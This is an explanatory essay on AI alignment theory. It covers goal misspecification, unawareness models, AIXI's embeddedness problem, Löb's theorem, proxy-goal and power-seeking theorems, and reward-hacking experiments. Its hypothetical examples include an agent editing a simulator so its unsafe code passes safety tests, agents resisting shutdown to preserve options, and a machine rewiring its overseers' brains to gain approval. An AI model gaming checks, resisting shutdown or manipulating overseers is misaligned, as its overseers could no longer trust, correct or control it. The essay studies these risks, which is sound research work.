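This is the best reply to Loosemore, because the machine in it is not overconfident about anything. It can doubt its senses, memory and logic, and revise all of them when people protest. It doesn't have to believe that its goal is correct, because it doesn't treat the goal as a claim that could be true or false. People are in a similar position with evolution. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but someone who learns this and keeps using contraception has not made a logical error.

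Loosemore replied with the example of a gardening machine whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The machine can predict that it will deliver charcoal to the kitchen, and it can hear the people there protesting. Loosemore argued that if it goes ahead, it is acting as though it believed its planner was always right, and that this amounts to a belief even if nobody wrote it down as one.

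The gardener plans badly, since its goal was to pick strawberries and it ends up with charcoal. Loosemore is right that a machine with this fault would not get far. But if the nanny's goal is a certain state of brain chemistry, the dopamine drip achieves it. The nanny would also have made few blunders while it was developing. It would have learned physics, medicine and persuasion as well as any other machine, because all of them help it to bring about that state.

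Loosemore has a better case if the nanny's goal is a sentence it has to interpret, such as "make people happy". It can then use everything it knows about people to work out what the sentence means, and their screams are evidence that it has misread it. One participant in the discussion noticed that the two sides were imagining different machines. Loosemore assumed a uniform system, in which a conflict between the goal and the rest of its knowledge could persist only if some special barrier protected it. His critics assumed that the goal component was separate from the start, so knowledge would need some special connection to reach it. Each side reasoned correctly from its own assumption. Which side is right therefore depends on how designers build the machine, and that can't be inferred from its superintelligence alone.

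Another participant compared a fixed goal to a faulty arithmetic routine that a programmer has patched into a learning machine. Whenever the machine checked a sum, the patch would take over and repeat the mistake. The comparison is slightly flawed, because the machine could detect the error by counting out seven apples and five more. A goal is harder to check than a sum because counting objects can't show whether it is wrong.

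The two sides also disagreed about checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what its programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had thought it an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. He argued that it could do so only if efficiency ranked above every other instruction, and that designers could rank efficiency lower. He is right that a rule about asking first is different from a goal of getting approval. But the rule is only as good as the machine's tests of what counts as an action and what counts as an honest answer, and those tests may be crude.

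Loosemore relied mostly on the number of constraints. In the discussion, he argued that a swarm system would choose something monstrous only if thousands of them failed at once and independently. This argument is weaker if the failures are not independent, and constraints learned from the same examples or the same reward could all be wrong in the same direction. The same worry applies to current AI systems, because their neural networks resemble his swarm systems more than his logical ones.

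His prediction about redesign is half right. A machine that found a weakness in its reasoning would have good reason to repair it, because better reasoning serves almost any goal, but it would have no such reason to replace the goal itself. The nanny might well turn itself into a subtle, self-critical machine that pays close attention to context, and then use those abilities to install the drips with less resistance.

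### Not knowing that one does not know

Loosemore's machine has heard the objections to its plan, but an agent may also fail to doubt something because the possibility has never occurred to it. Economists and logicians call this unawareness, and they have found it surprisingly hard to express mathematically.

These arguments usually use a state-space model, which begins with a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, and the agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. Many such models assume negative introspection, which means that if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. This is reasonable for questions the agent has considered, but not for possibilities that never occurred to it. When the economist Oliver Hart was planning to build a house, he did not foresee that city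 regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted, so he could hardly have known that he didn't know whether they would.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example with three states, based on Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if another dog gets in. When neither makes a sound, Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson doesn't think to draw any conclusion from silence.

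| State | What happened | What Watson hears | States he considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A man broke in | The dog barks | a |
| b | A dog got in | The cat howls | b |
| c | Nobody came | Nothing | a, b, c |

Watson knows that a man broke in only in state a, so he lacks this knowledge in b and c. To know that he lacks it, he would have to rule out a. He can do so in b, where he knows from the howling that the intruder was a dog. In c he can't rule out a, where he would have known about the man. Negative introspection therefore fails in c, because he doesn't know that a man broke in and doesn't know that he doesn't know it.

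Dekel and colleagues argued that a model of this kind doesn't capture unawareness. If Watson counts as unaware of an event when he has no knowledge about it at any level, then in state c he is unaware of the man but aware of being unaware of him. A person can know that there are things he hasn't thought of, but it makes no sense for him to know exactly which things they are.

They then set out three conditions that any account of unawareness should meet:

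- *Plausibility:* someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it happened, and doesn't know that he doesn't know.
- *KU introspection:* nobody ever knows that he is unaware of a particular event.
- *AU introspection:* someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

If Watson is unaware of the man, AU introspection implies that he is also unaware of being unaware of him. Plausibility then implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of the man. But KU introspection makes "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the man" true in every state, so Watson doesn't know something that is true in every state. Most models assume that agents know whatever is true in every state, so in those models the three conditions together imply that Watson can never be unaware of anything.

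Giving up that assumption doesn't help much. If Watson knows everything that follows from each thing he knows, then being unaware of one event means he knows nothing, because whatever is true in every state follows from anything. Dekel and colleagues found a model that avoids both assumptions and lets Watson know some things while being unaware of others. But when they added the mild requirement that someone who is aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as that it either happened or didn't, anyone unaware of one thing was unaware of everything and knew nothing. The result covers all "standard" models, in which every statement is either true or false in every state and whether the agent knows a statement depends only on the states where it is true.

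They traced the problem to these models' use of a state as both the economist's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of something, its description should leave that thing out, but a standard state leaves out nothing. The theorem shows that one mathematical tool can't represent unawareness under these conditions, not that unawareness is impossible.

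*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) later replaced the standard model's single set of states with several, each described in a richer or poorer vocabulary, so that an agent can reason within a poorer set without noticing that it is poorer. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) kept the standard model but revised the assumption that agents know whatever is true in every state.

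Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, went further and denied that the 1998 theorems support their famous conclusion. Some states in a model describe situations that could really arise, while others only represent what the agent has in mind. Dekel and colleagues had imposed their conditions on both, but Fritz and Lederman imposed them only on the real states and constructed a standard model in which the agent is unaware of something. They also found a new way for standard models to fail, which depends on assuming that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. They doubted this assumption for some kinds of awareness.

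The kinds of unawareness they distinguished are useful for thinking about machines. An agent may be unaware of something because it isn't attending to it, has no concept of it, or can't process it. Holmes needed only one remark to draw a police inspector's attention to a dog that did nothing in the night, but a remark would not have supplied a missing concept. If the cleaning robot hasn't considered allergies, a cough may be enough to remind it, but if it has no idea what an illness is, it will first have to learn.

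Many theoretical agents spread their probabilities over a fixed list of possibilities. Such an agent can be very unsure which item on the list is true, but it is certain that one of them is. It has no opinion about possibilities missing from the list, not even that they are unlikely, so the obvious remedy is to make the list longer.

### AIXI and the anvil

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent with about as long a list as anyone could ask for. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its list contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, a class that mathematicians call lower semicomputable. Before AIXI has seen anything, simpler environments get more weight. If ν is an environment and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, its weight is 2^(−K(ν)), and AIXI predicts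 what it will receive by adding up the predictions of all the environments:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions)

AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

AIXI's list of possible environments includes those that send it any observations and rewards a program could produce, but none that changes how AIXI itself chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's idea that mind and body are separate, because it acts on its environment from outside and nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. If someone ran AIXI on a computer in a room, it could learn a great deal about the computer but could therefore never represent the idea that its own choices depended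 on that computer. *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

A longer list of possible environments would not fix this, because AIXI itself can't be on the list. No program can approximate AIXI's calculations in the way the list requires. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a world with two AIXIs. Each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is missing from both lists. The proofs that AIXI learns well assume that the true environment is on the list, so they no longer apply.

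Hutter suggested a practical answer, which *The Problem with AIXI* discusses. A person would watch AIXI and lower its reward a little as it began to lift the anvil, or raise its reward as it moved away from the edge of a volcano. AIXI would learn to expect poor rewards near such things and avoid them. AIXI's defenders add that every learner needs this sort of help, and that small children survive because their parents watch them. That is a fair point, but children eventually grasp that they can die, and can then recognise dangers nobody has warned them about. AIXI could generalise from the anvil only by finding patterns in its rewards. It might learn that heavy falling objects precede low rewards without learning why an unfamiliar poison would matter.

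AIXI's mathematics does contain something close to an idea of death. The probabilities in its environments can add up to less than one, and some theorists interpret the shortfall as the chance that its percepts will stop. An agent can then assign no further reward to what follows, but it still can't infer from this that damage to a particular machine would make its percepts stop. Another possible fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. Researchers have usually assumed, without proving it, that this fails. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports both positive and negative results for a version called joint AIXI.

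In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI researcher Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a theory of how to reason well when the truth isn't among the hypotheses an agent considers. Roughly, the agent works with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prepares for the worst case in each set.

AIXI shows that a well-defined agent can plan superbly while being completely blind to itself, but it is weaker evidence about machines that people might build. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, proved that no algorithm can converge on AIXI's exact behavior, even if it revises its answer forever, although such an algorithm can converge on agents that are nearly as good. A computable agent doesn't face AIXI's particular obstacle to modeling itself. It can't simulate itself in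 full detail and still have time to act, but it can hold a rough model of itself, including the fact that an anvil would destroy it.

An agent without a model of its own place in the world is more likely to harm itself and anything nearby by accident. Giving it that model would make it less clumsy, but would also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

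Even an agent that could represent itself perfectly could not prove that its own reasoning was reliable. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 about formal systems (sets of axioms and rules of proof) that are strong enough to express arithmetic and therefore statements about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P.

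The proof uses a self-referring sentence S, which is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove "if S is provable, then P", because that is what S amounts to.
2. It can also prove that S is provable, because it can check its own proofs. Putting the two together, it proves P. The system can follow this argument itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
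3. By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P". It therefore proves "if S is provable, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. It can now prove that S is provable, and P follows.

A system that could prove "if I can prove that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The same holds for any other statement, so a consistent system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only if it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove that all its proofs are correct could prove every falsehood.

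This matters for a machine that can improve itself. Suppose the cleaning robot acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it could upgrade to a much faster version that uses the same rules of proof. It can't check every future action in advance, so it would need to prove that any action the new version proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can't do this in general. It could prove that a version with weaker rules is reliable, but that version could do the same only for a still weaker successor, and so on. Researchers who study self-modifying agents call this the Löbian obstacle.

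The theorem partly supports Loosemore. A logical machine that held the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility as an axiom, stating that all its own proofs are sound, would contradict itself much as he predicted. But a machine doesn't need that axiom to act on its conclusions. A pocket calculator displays its answers without any theorem about its own accuracy, and a planner can carry out its highest-scoring plan in the same way.

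An agent that reasons with probabilities and experience can also avoid the obstacle. People trust arithmetic without having proved its consistency, largely because it has worked so far, and a machine could trust its own methods on similar evidence. It would give up certainty, and its confidence would be only as good as its record in cases like the one it faces.

### What a very capable agent could still miss

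All four kinds of failure are possible in principle, but capability affects them differently. Factual mistakes that interfere with the agent's goal should become rarer as it grows more capable, because it has every reason to correct them. Mistakes that don't affect the goal may persist. For example, a robot that cares only about dust has little reason to find out whether the neighbour's cat has drunk the sealant.

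Mistakes in reasoning should also become rarer, especially where the agent can compare its predictions with results. They are likely to last longest in plans it can try only once, because it has no record to learn from. No proof can remove the remaining doubt, and how accurately current AI models judge their own reliability has to be measured.

Everyone always lacks some concepts. Dekel and colleagues gave the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who had not foreseen the possibility of AIDS, which did not mean she was stupid. A very capable agent would probably know that it too was missing something, and might allow for surprises. But it is unlikely to lack the idea that its designers wanted something else, because it needs that idea to predict what people will do when they see the tape on the sensor.

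Great capability offers the least protection against a bad goal, since an agent can learn from all its errors without counting the goal as one of them. Recognizing the limits of its knowledge about everything else may even make it more effective. The robot might ask a chemist whether the sealant will hold, get a second opinion and test a corner of the carpet first. It would have no similar reason to ask whether the family wanted the carpet sealed, unless its designers had built it to be uncertain about its goal and to treat what people say as evidence about that goal.

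## Mathematical models of a flawed goal pursued with growing power

Greater capability doesn't always make a bad goal more harmful, even if the agent never questions that goal. Researchers have used simplified mathematical models to work out when more power causes a flawed goal to produce serious losses. Disagreements are mostly about whether the proofs' assumptions fit real machines.

### What a faster computer adds

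Consider a chess program that plans by trying every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until its time runs out. If there are about 35 options at each turn, looking one turn further multiplies the work by 35. On a computer a million times faster, the program can look d turns further, where 35^d = 10^6. This gives

d = log 10^6 / log 35 ≈ 3.9

A computer a million times faster can therefore look about four turns further ahead, two for each player. Pruning, which means skipping lines of play that can't change the program's choice, extends this. With ideal pruning, each extra turn multiplies the work by only about the square root of 35, so the faster computer can look about 7.8 turns further.

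Four turns can decide a chess game, but a chess program still considers only legal moves. Similarly, a cleaning robot that plans with a fixed list of actions, such as driving, turning and sweeping, would use a faster processor to find a better route around the furniture. It wouldn't tape over its sensor, because taping isn't one of the actions it can plan with.

Speed shortens the time people have to react, which was Wiener's worry. A planner that took a year to make a decision would need about 32 seconds on the faster machine.

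A system that learns can gain much more, because it can use the extra computing both to improve its model of the world and to search further. A better model also reduces the computing needed to search. If the chess program learned to consider only the three most promising options at each turn, the same increase in speed would let it search about 12.6 turns further ahead. A learning robot might also discover that the dust reading depends on the sensor as well as the floor, which it would need to know to think of the tape. Programs that rewrite their own rules of thumb, as EURISKO did in the 1980s, can also go beyond a fixed list.

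How much a learner gains depends on the task. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that nobody can beat a good human player at noughts and crosses by being cleverer, and that chaotic systems such as the weather may stay hard for any machine to predict. She expects many other tasks to leave a lot of room for improvement, but thinks it is an open question how much.

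### When a goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot with a proxy goal that omits some of the things its owner values. In the model, the world is a list of attributes, and the owner wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot keeps changing the world to score as high as possible on the attributes its goal includes.

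Suppose a family has 100 units of money to divide between cleanliness, a, and everything else, b. The family's utility is U = ln a + ln b, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less than the unit before it. A robot controls the budget, and its proxy for U includes only a.

| Cleanliness (a) | Everything else (b) | Family's utility (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
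| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

If the house starts out filthy, the robot helps at first. Moving from (10, 90) to (50, 50) raises both its score and the family's utility, so the family might reasonably conclude that the proxy works. After that, the score keeps rising while utility falls. Going from 50 to 100 units of cleanliness can add only 0.69 to U, but each tenfold cut in b subtracts 2.30, and the robot can make any number of these cuts.

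Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved when this kind of loss is unavoidable. Choose any level of utility u, however low, and call a state acceptable if it is physically possible and gives the owner at least u. Their theorem has two main conditions:

- *Compactness:* for every u, the set of acceptable states is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
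- *A low enough floor:* at least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it counts, but omits at least one, eventually leaves the owner with a utility of u or less. The proof is short:

1. Compactness guarantees that one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy score.
2. Starting from that state, the robot can take a little from an omitted attribute, which costs it no points, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that it counts.
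3. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable. A robot that keeps pushing its score towards the maximum must therefore leave the acceptable states behind.

The household example illustrates the theorem but isn't strictly a case of it, because the theorem requires a utility function that is also defined for negative quantities, and the logarithm is defined only for positive ones.

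Changing the example shows why the conditions matter. If the family's utility were simply a + b, the robot could spend all 100 units on cleaning without making the family worse off. Compactness fails here because a can rise without limit while b falls by the same amount. With the original utility, if the bank refuses to let the robot reduce b below 10, the robot stops at (90, 10) and U never falls below 6.80.

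Compactness is most plausible when each extra unit of a thing benefits people less than the last, or requires them to give up more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they reward the system only for revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate that total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

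The theorem holds however intelligent the robot is. A slow and stupid robot would cause the same loss if it could keep raising its score and nobody stopped it, so in this model capability determines how far the robot gets and how quickly. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the robot pursues the same proxy forever.

If the owner can update the proxy at regular intervals, the loss is no longer inevitable. But the owner is guaranteed to benefit only if the robot doesn't waste resources, the proxy always counts the attributes that matter most at the time, and the robot changes the world only a little between updates. If the robot could waste resources, it might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must also not obstruct the updates, but their model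 includes no reason for it to cooperate.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer might respond by describing the goal more fully. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about people's preferences a safe goal would need. They studied what they call consequentialist goals, which score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

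One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designers reward it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors detect a problem and shut down part of the grid to protect it, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably never get a code change accepted.

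To make this comparison general, they define two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy chosen without any information about the world or people's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network roughly follows such a policy, and it falls over and lies there. The second is the best result from a highly capable agent that maximises a goal chosen without any such information. This agent would know how to rearrange the world but would do so for an essentially arbitrary purpose. They expect its result to be far worse than the robot's, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

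Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that the goal must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The two are multiplied because the agent may be unable to bring about a particular good outcome, so the designer has to describe alternatives as well.

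The minimum can be small. If p is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001 on the same scale, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any designer could provide. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are vastly rarer or much harder to attain. Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent, including all its future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes.

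This argument assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so you learn nothing about how people would feel about one blackout from how they feel about another. Real preferences have patterns, and a machine that learns from examples depends on them. Marklund and colleagues also proved a version in which the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But that version assumes the groups are independent of each other, so it doesn't cover a machine that learns a broad principle, such as that people dislike blackouts, and applies it everywhere.

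Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designers fix the goal before the agent learns about its environment. The result is therefore less relevant to a system that people keep correcting. It also doesn't apply directly to a system that stops learning before people use it, because such a system may not be maximising anything by then. They leave open whether these systems are safe.

Their other main result, "Goldilocks' law", concerns agents with limited capability. They penalise an agent for straying too far from the best uninformed behaviour, and show that with a strong enough penalty some proxy can produce better results than that behaviour, even if the proxy contains very little information about what people want. (Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better plans, use a similar idea.) But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. A designer would still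 have to find them, and the right amount of capability for one proxy could be too much for another.

### Why many goals favour power

None of these results depends on the agent trying to stay switched on. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally that many goals would give an agent a reason to stay on, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of that argument into theorems.

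Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to room A, and the second leads to a hall from which it can enter room B, C or D. It stays in whichever room it enters and receives that room's reward forever. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to have the highest one. Three of the four rooms are behind the second door, so an agent that maximizes its long-run reward chooses that door with probability 3/4.

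Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent can do on average across many possible reward functions. If each room's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's expected reward is 1/2 from the single room behind the first door and 3/4 from the best of the three rooms behind the second, so the second door gives it more power.

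Their theorems apply to any reward function, not only to random ones, and cover every way of reassigning its rewards to the available states. If the rewards in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the rooms. The second door is best in 18 and the first in 6. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that it is best in at least as many of these assignments as the alternative. The general theorems don't guarantee the three-to-one majority found in this example.

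The example becomes more worrying if room A represents being switched off. An agent that is switched off stays in one state and can't reach the many states open to it while it is on. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the rules of movement stay the same but a different reward function replaces the usual score. Avoiding the ghosts still tends to be best, because dying leaves Pac-Man stuck on a single "game over" screen.

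These results apply to agents that choose the best possible policy in a world with finitely many states and always know which state they are in. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, as the three rooms contain a copy of the one room. Real environments are often too irregular to meet this condition, and real agents are rarely optimal, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise.

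The shutdown result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Suppose each door opened onto a hall with a random reward of its own, and the agent cared only about its next reward. It would be equally likely to choose either door, because the number of rooms beyond the hall wouldn't matter.

### Whether real goals are like random ones

Three in four is a proportion of possible goals, not the probability that designers will build an agent with one of them. If designers make room A the most rewarding, the agent will choose the first door every time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people don't choose rewards at random and usually try to specify good ones, but add that it may still be hard to find goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

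*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes two philosophers' criticisms. Gallow argues that some intermediate aims are useful for most goals, but doubts that power is one of them. Thorstad argues that the formal theorems don't show what people take them to show, and don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney also objects that the theorems rely on specific assumptions about the agent's goals and environment, such as that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time.

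He tried to find a more general result. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and cares only about the final outcome. Each plan gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He draws the agent's preferences at random, without favouring any outcome.

The random agent is more likely to choose an option that offers every lottery another does and some more. If the option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. For options that offer different lotteries, Tarsney checked whether one set would contain the other if the outcomes were rearranged. He found that the agent is at least as likely to choose the option with the larger set, and strictly more likely if that set exceeds the smaller one in every direction.

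Many options can't be ranked in any of these ways, because they offer different kinds of power. Imagine four possible outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A booster lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values only one of them at 1. Their expected utilities are:

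| | Shield | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the shield and the hard-to-please agent chooses the booster. Nobody can predict which one an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney proved that any complete ranking of options by power has this problem unless it uses more information about the agent's goals.

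The problem matters less for an agent that could gain almost complete control over what happens. An agent with almost any goal would want such control, unless its prospects were already very good or seizing control required too great a sacrifice. But where even the strongest agents face powerful rivals, knowing that power is generally useful may not help us much to predict what any of them will do. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

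Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals, or that one agent's gain in power always comes at another's expense. To illustrate the second point, he imagines a group of polite friends ordering pizza. Each would accept any suggestion from the others, so each has complete power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and won't give way are more likely to compete for power, but neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues worked out exactly when that would happen.

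### When stronger optimisation is harmless

In the household example, the robot keeps taking money from the family because raising a always raises its score. If the score instead stopped rising once a reached 60, the robot would have no reason to go beyond (60, 40), where U is 7.78, almost as high as its maximum of 7.82. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a proxy that never stops rising.

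Grace notes that an agent with an easily satisfied goal, or one that cares only about the near future, may have no interest in controlling everything. For example, someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't use that time to gather resources for playing better chess. But an easily satisfied goal gives the robot no reason to protect what the goal omits. It could reach 60 wastefully and leave the family with nothing else. It might also go on using resources to make sure it had reached the target, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

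A proxy that gives something too little weight is also much less dangerous than one that ignores it. Suppose the robot maximises w ln a + (1 − w) ln b, where w is the weight it gives to cleanliness, and the family wants w to be 0.5. The robot chooses a = 100w, so a weight of 0.6 lowers the family's utility by only 0.04, however powerful the robot is. Even with a weight of 0.99, the family's utility is still 4.60, but with a weight of 1 it falls without limit as the robot grows more powerful.

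This is close to Grace's objection to Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. She argues that his examples remove a whole component, such as the dislike of boredom. A person writing down human values from memory might forget one, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But programs that learn from many pictures of faces rarely leave out the nose. If machines learn values the same way, she expects their errors to be small too. The household example only partly supports her argument, because the robot stops in time only if the harm to b becomes severe enough to make up for b's low weight.

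Errors in a proxy can also be small in almost all cases and enormous in a few. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give answers that score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. Developers usually add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward.

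"Catastrophic Goodhart" shows that penalizing a model for departing from its original behavior works if the errors in its reward are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. Relaxing the penalty then lets the best policy achieve arbitrarily high real utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

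Suppose the scores have a heavy tail, so that the original model gives an answer with an absurd score of at least a million points once in a trillion tries. A new policy could give such an answer once in every thousand tries and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least about 1,000, but its KL divergence from the original model, which the penalty measures, would be only about 0.02. If the tail were light, with the chance of a score above t equal to e^(−t), the same divergence could raise the average by only about 0.2.

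"Catastrophic" in the paper's title therefore means that the benefit of training can disappear, and the result doesn't imply a disaster for people. Kwa and colleagues also measured real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common in the real world. Measured curves of over-optimisation can show when a proxy starts to fail, but a short test could easily miss an error that occurs once in a trillion tries.

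Reversible changes also give an agent less reason to seek power. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the two states give it almost the same power. The difference is at most 0.01 if rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent values a reward one step later at 99 per cent of an immediate one. They also suggest that an agent will tend not to break a vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage and would lose options.

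But the theorem is about what the agent itself can reverse. The cleaning robot can unlock the front door after locking it, so the robot loses almost no power by locking it, even though the family can't get in. The robot can't reverse its own shutdown, so it may still have a reason to resist being switched off, even though the family can switch it on again.

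## Experiments that raise capability while the goal stays flawed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a robot keeps raising an incomplete score, it will eventually ruin something the score leaves out. Their proof doesn't show whether a real learning system would reach that point, or how much warning its designers would have. To find out, a researcher would ideally give the same flawed goal to several agents that differed only in capability, then compare each agent's score with how well it did what its designers wanted.

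It is hard to make an AI system more capable while keeping its goal the same. Developers usually raise capability by training a system for longer or training a larger one, and the new system may learn different goals along with its new skills. Researchers could control for this fairly well in the small simulated worlds they used up to about 2022. Language-model studies from 2025 and 2026 involve far more capable systems, but the models they compare also differ in how their developers trained them.

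### Larger networks and sudden failures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, came closest to the ideal design. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards and judged the agents by a "true" reward not used in training. Some proxies gave too little weight to something that mattered, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too few places. For each proxy they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

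In one traffic simulation, the true goal was mainly to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. The agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a slip road, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The many cars already on the highway could then drive faster, which raised the average speed. But the average commute became much longer because people were stuck on the slip road.

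As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly when networks above a certain size switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A designer who had tested only the smaller traffic agents would have seen them merge normally and had little reason to expect larger ones to block the slip road. Several automatic detectors compared a new agent's behaviour with that of a trusted one, but each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

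The proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated only in the merging example. In the others, a designer who checked the correlation would have found that the two usually rose together, yet some of those agents still hacked their reward.

The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards went up. One would expect this if pursuing a goal efficiently harms only the things that compete with it.

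Whether two of the five harmful cases count as failures also depends on what one takes the true reward to be. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both the use of intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. A health official might welcome that result, but it counted as a failure because the true reward included the political cost of restricting people before they could see many signs of infection. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network. The blocked slip road is a clearer failure, because it is hard to imagine anyone preferring it.

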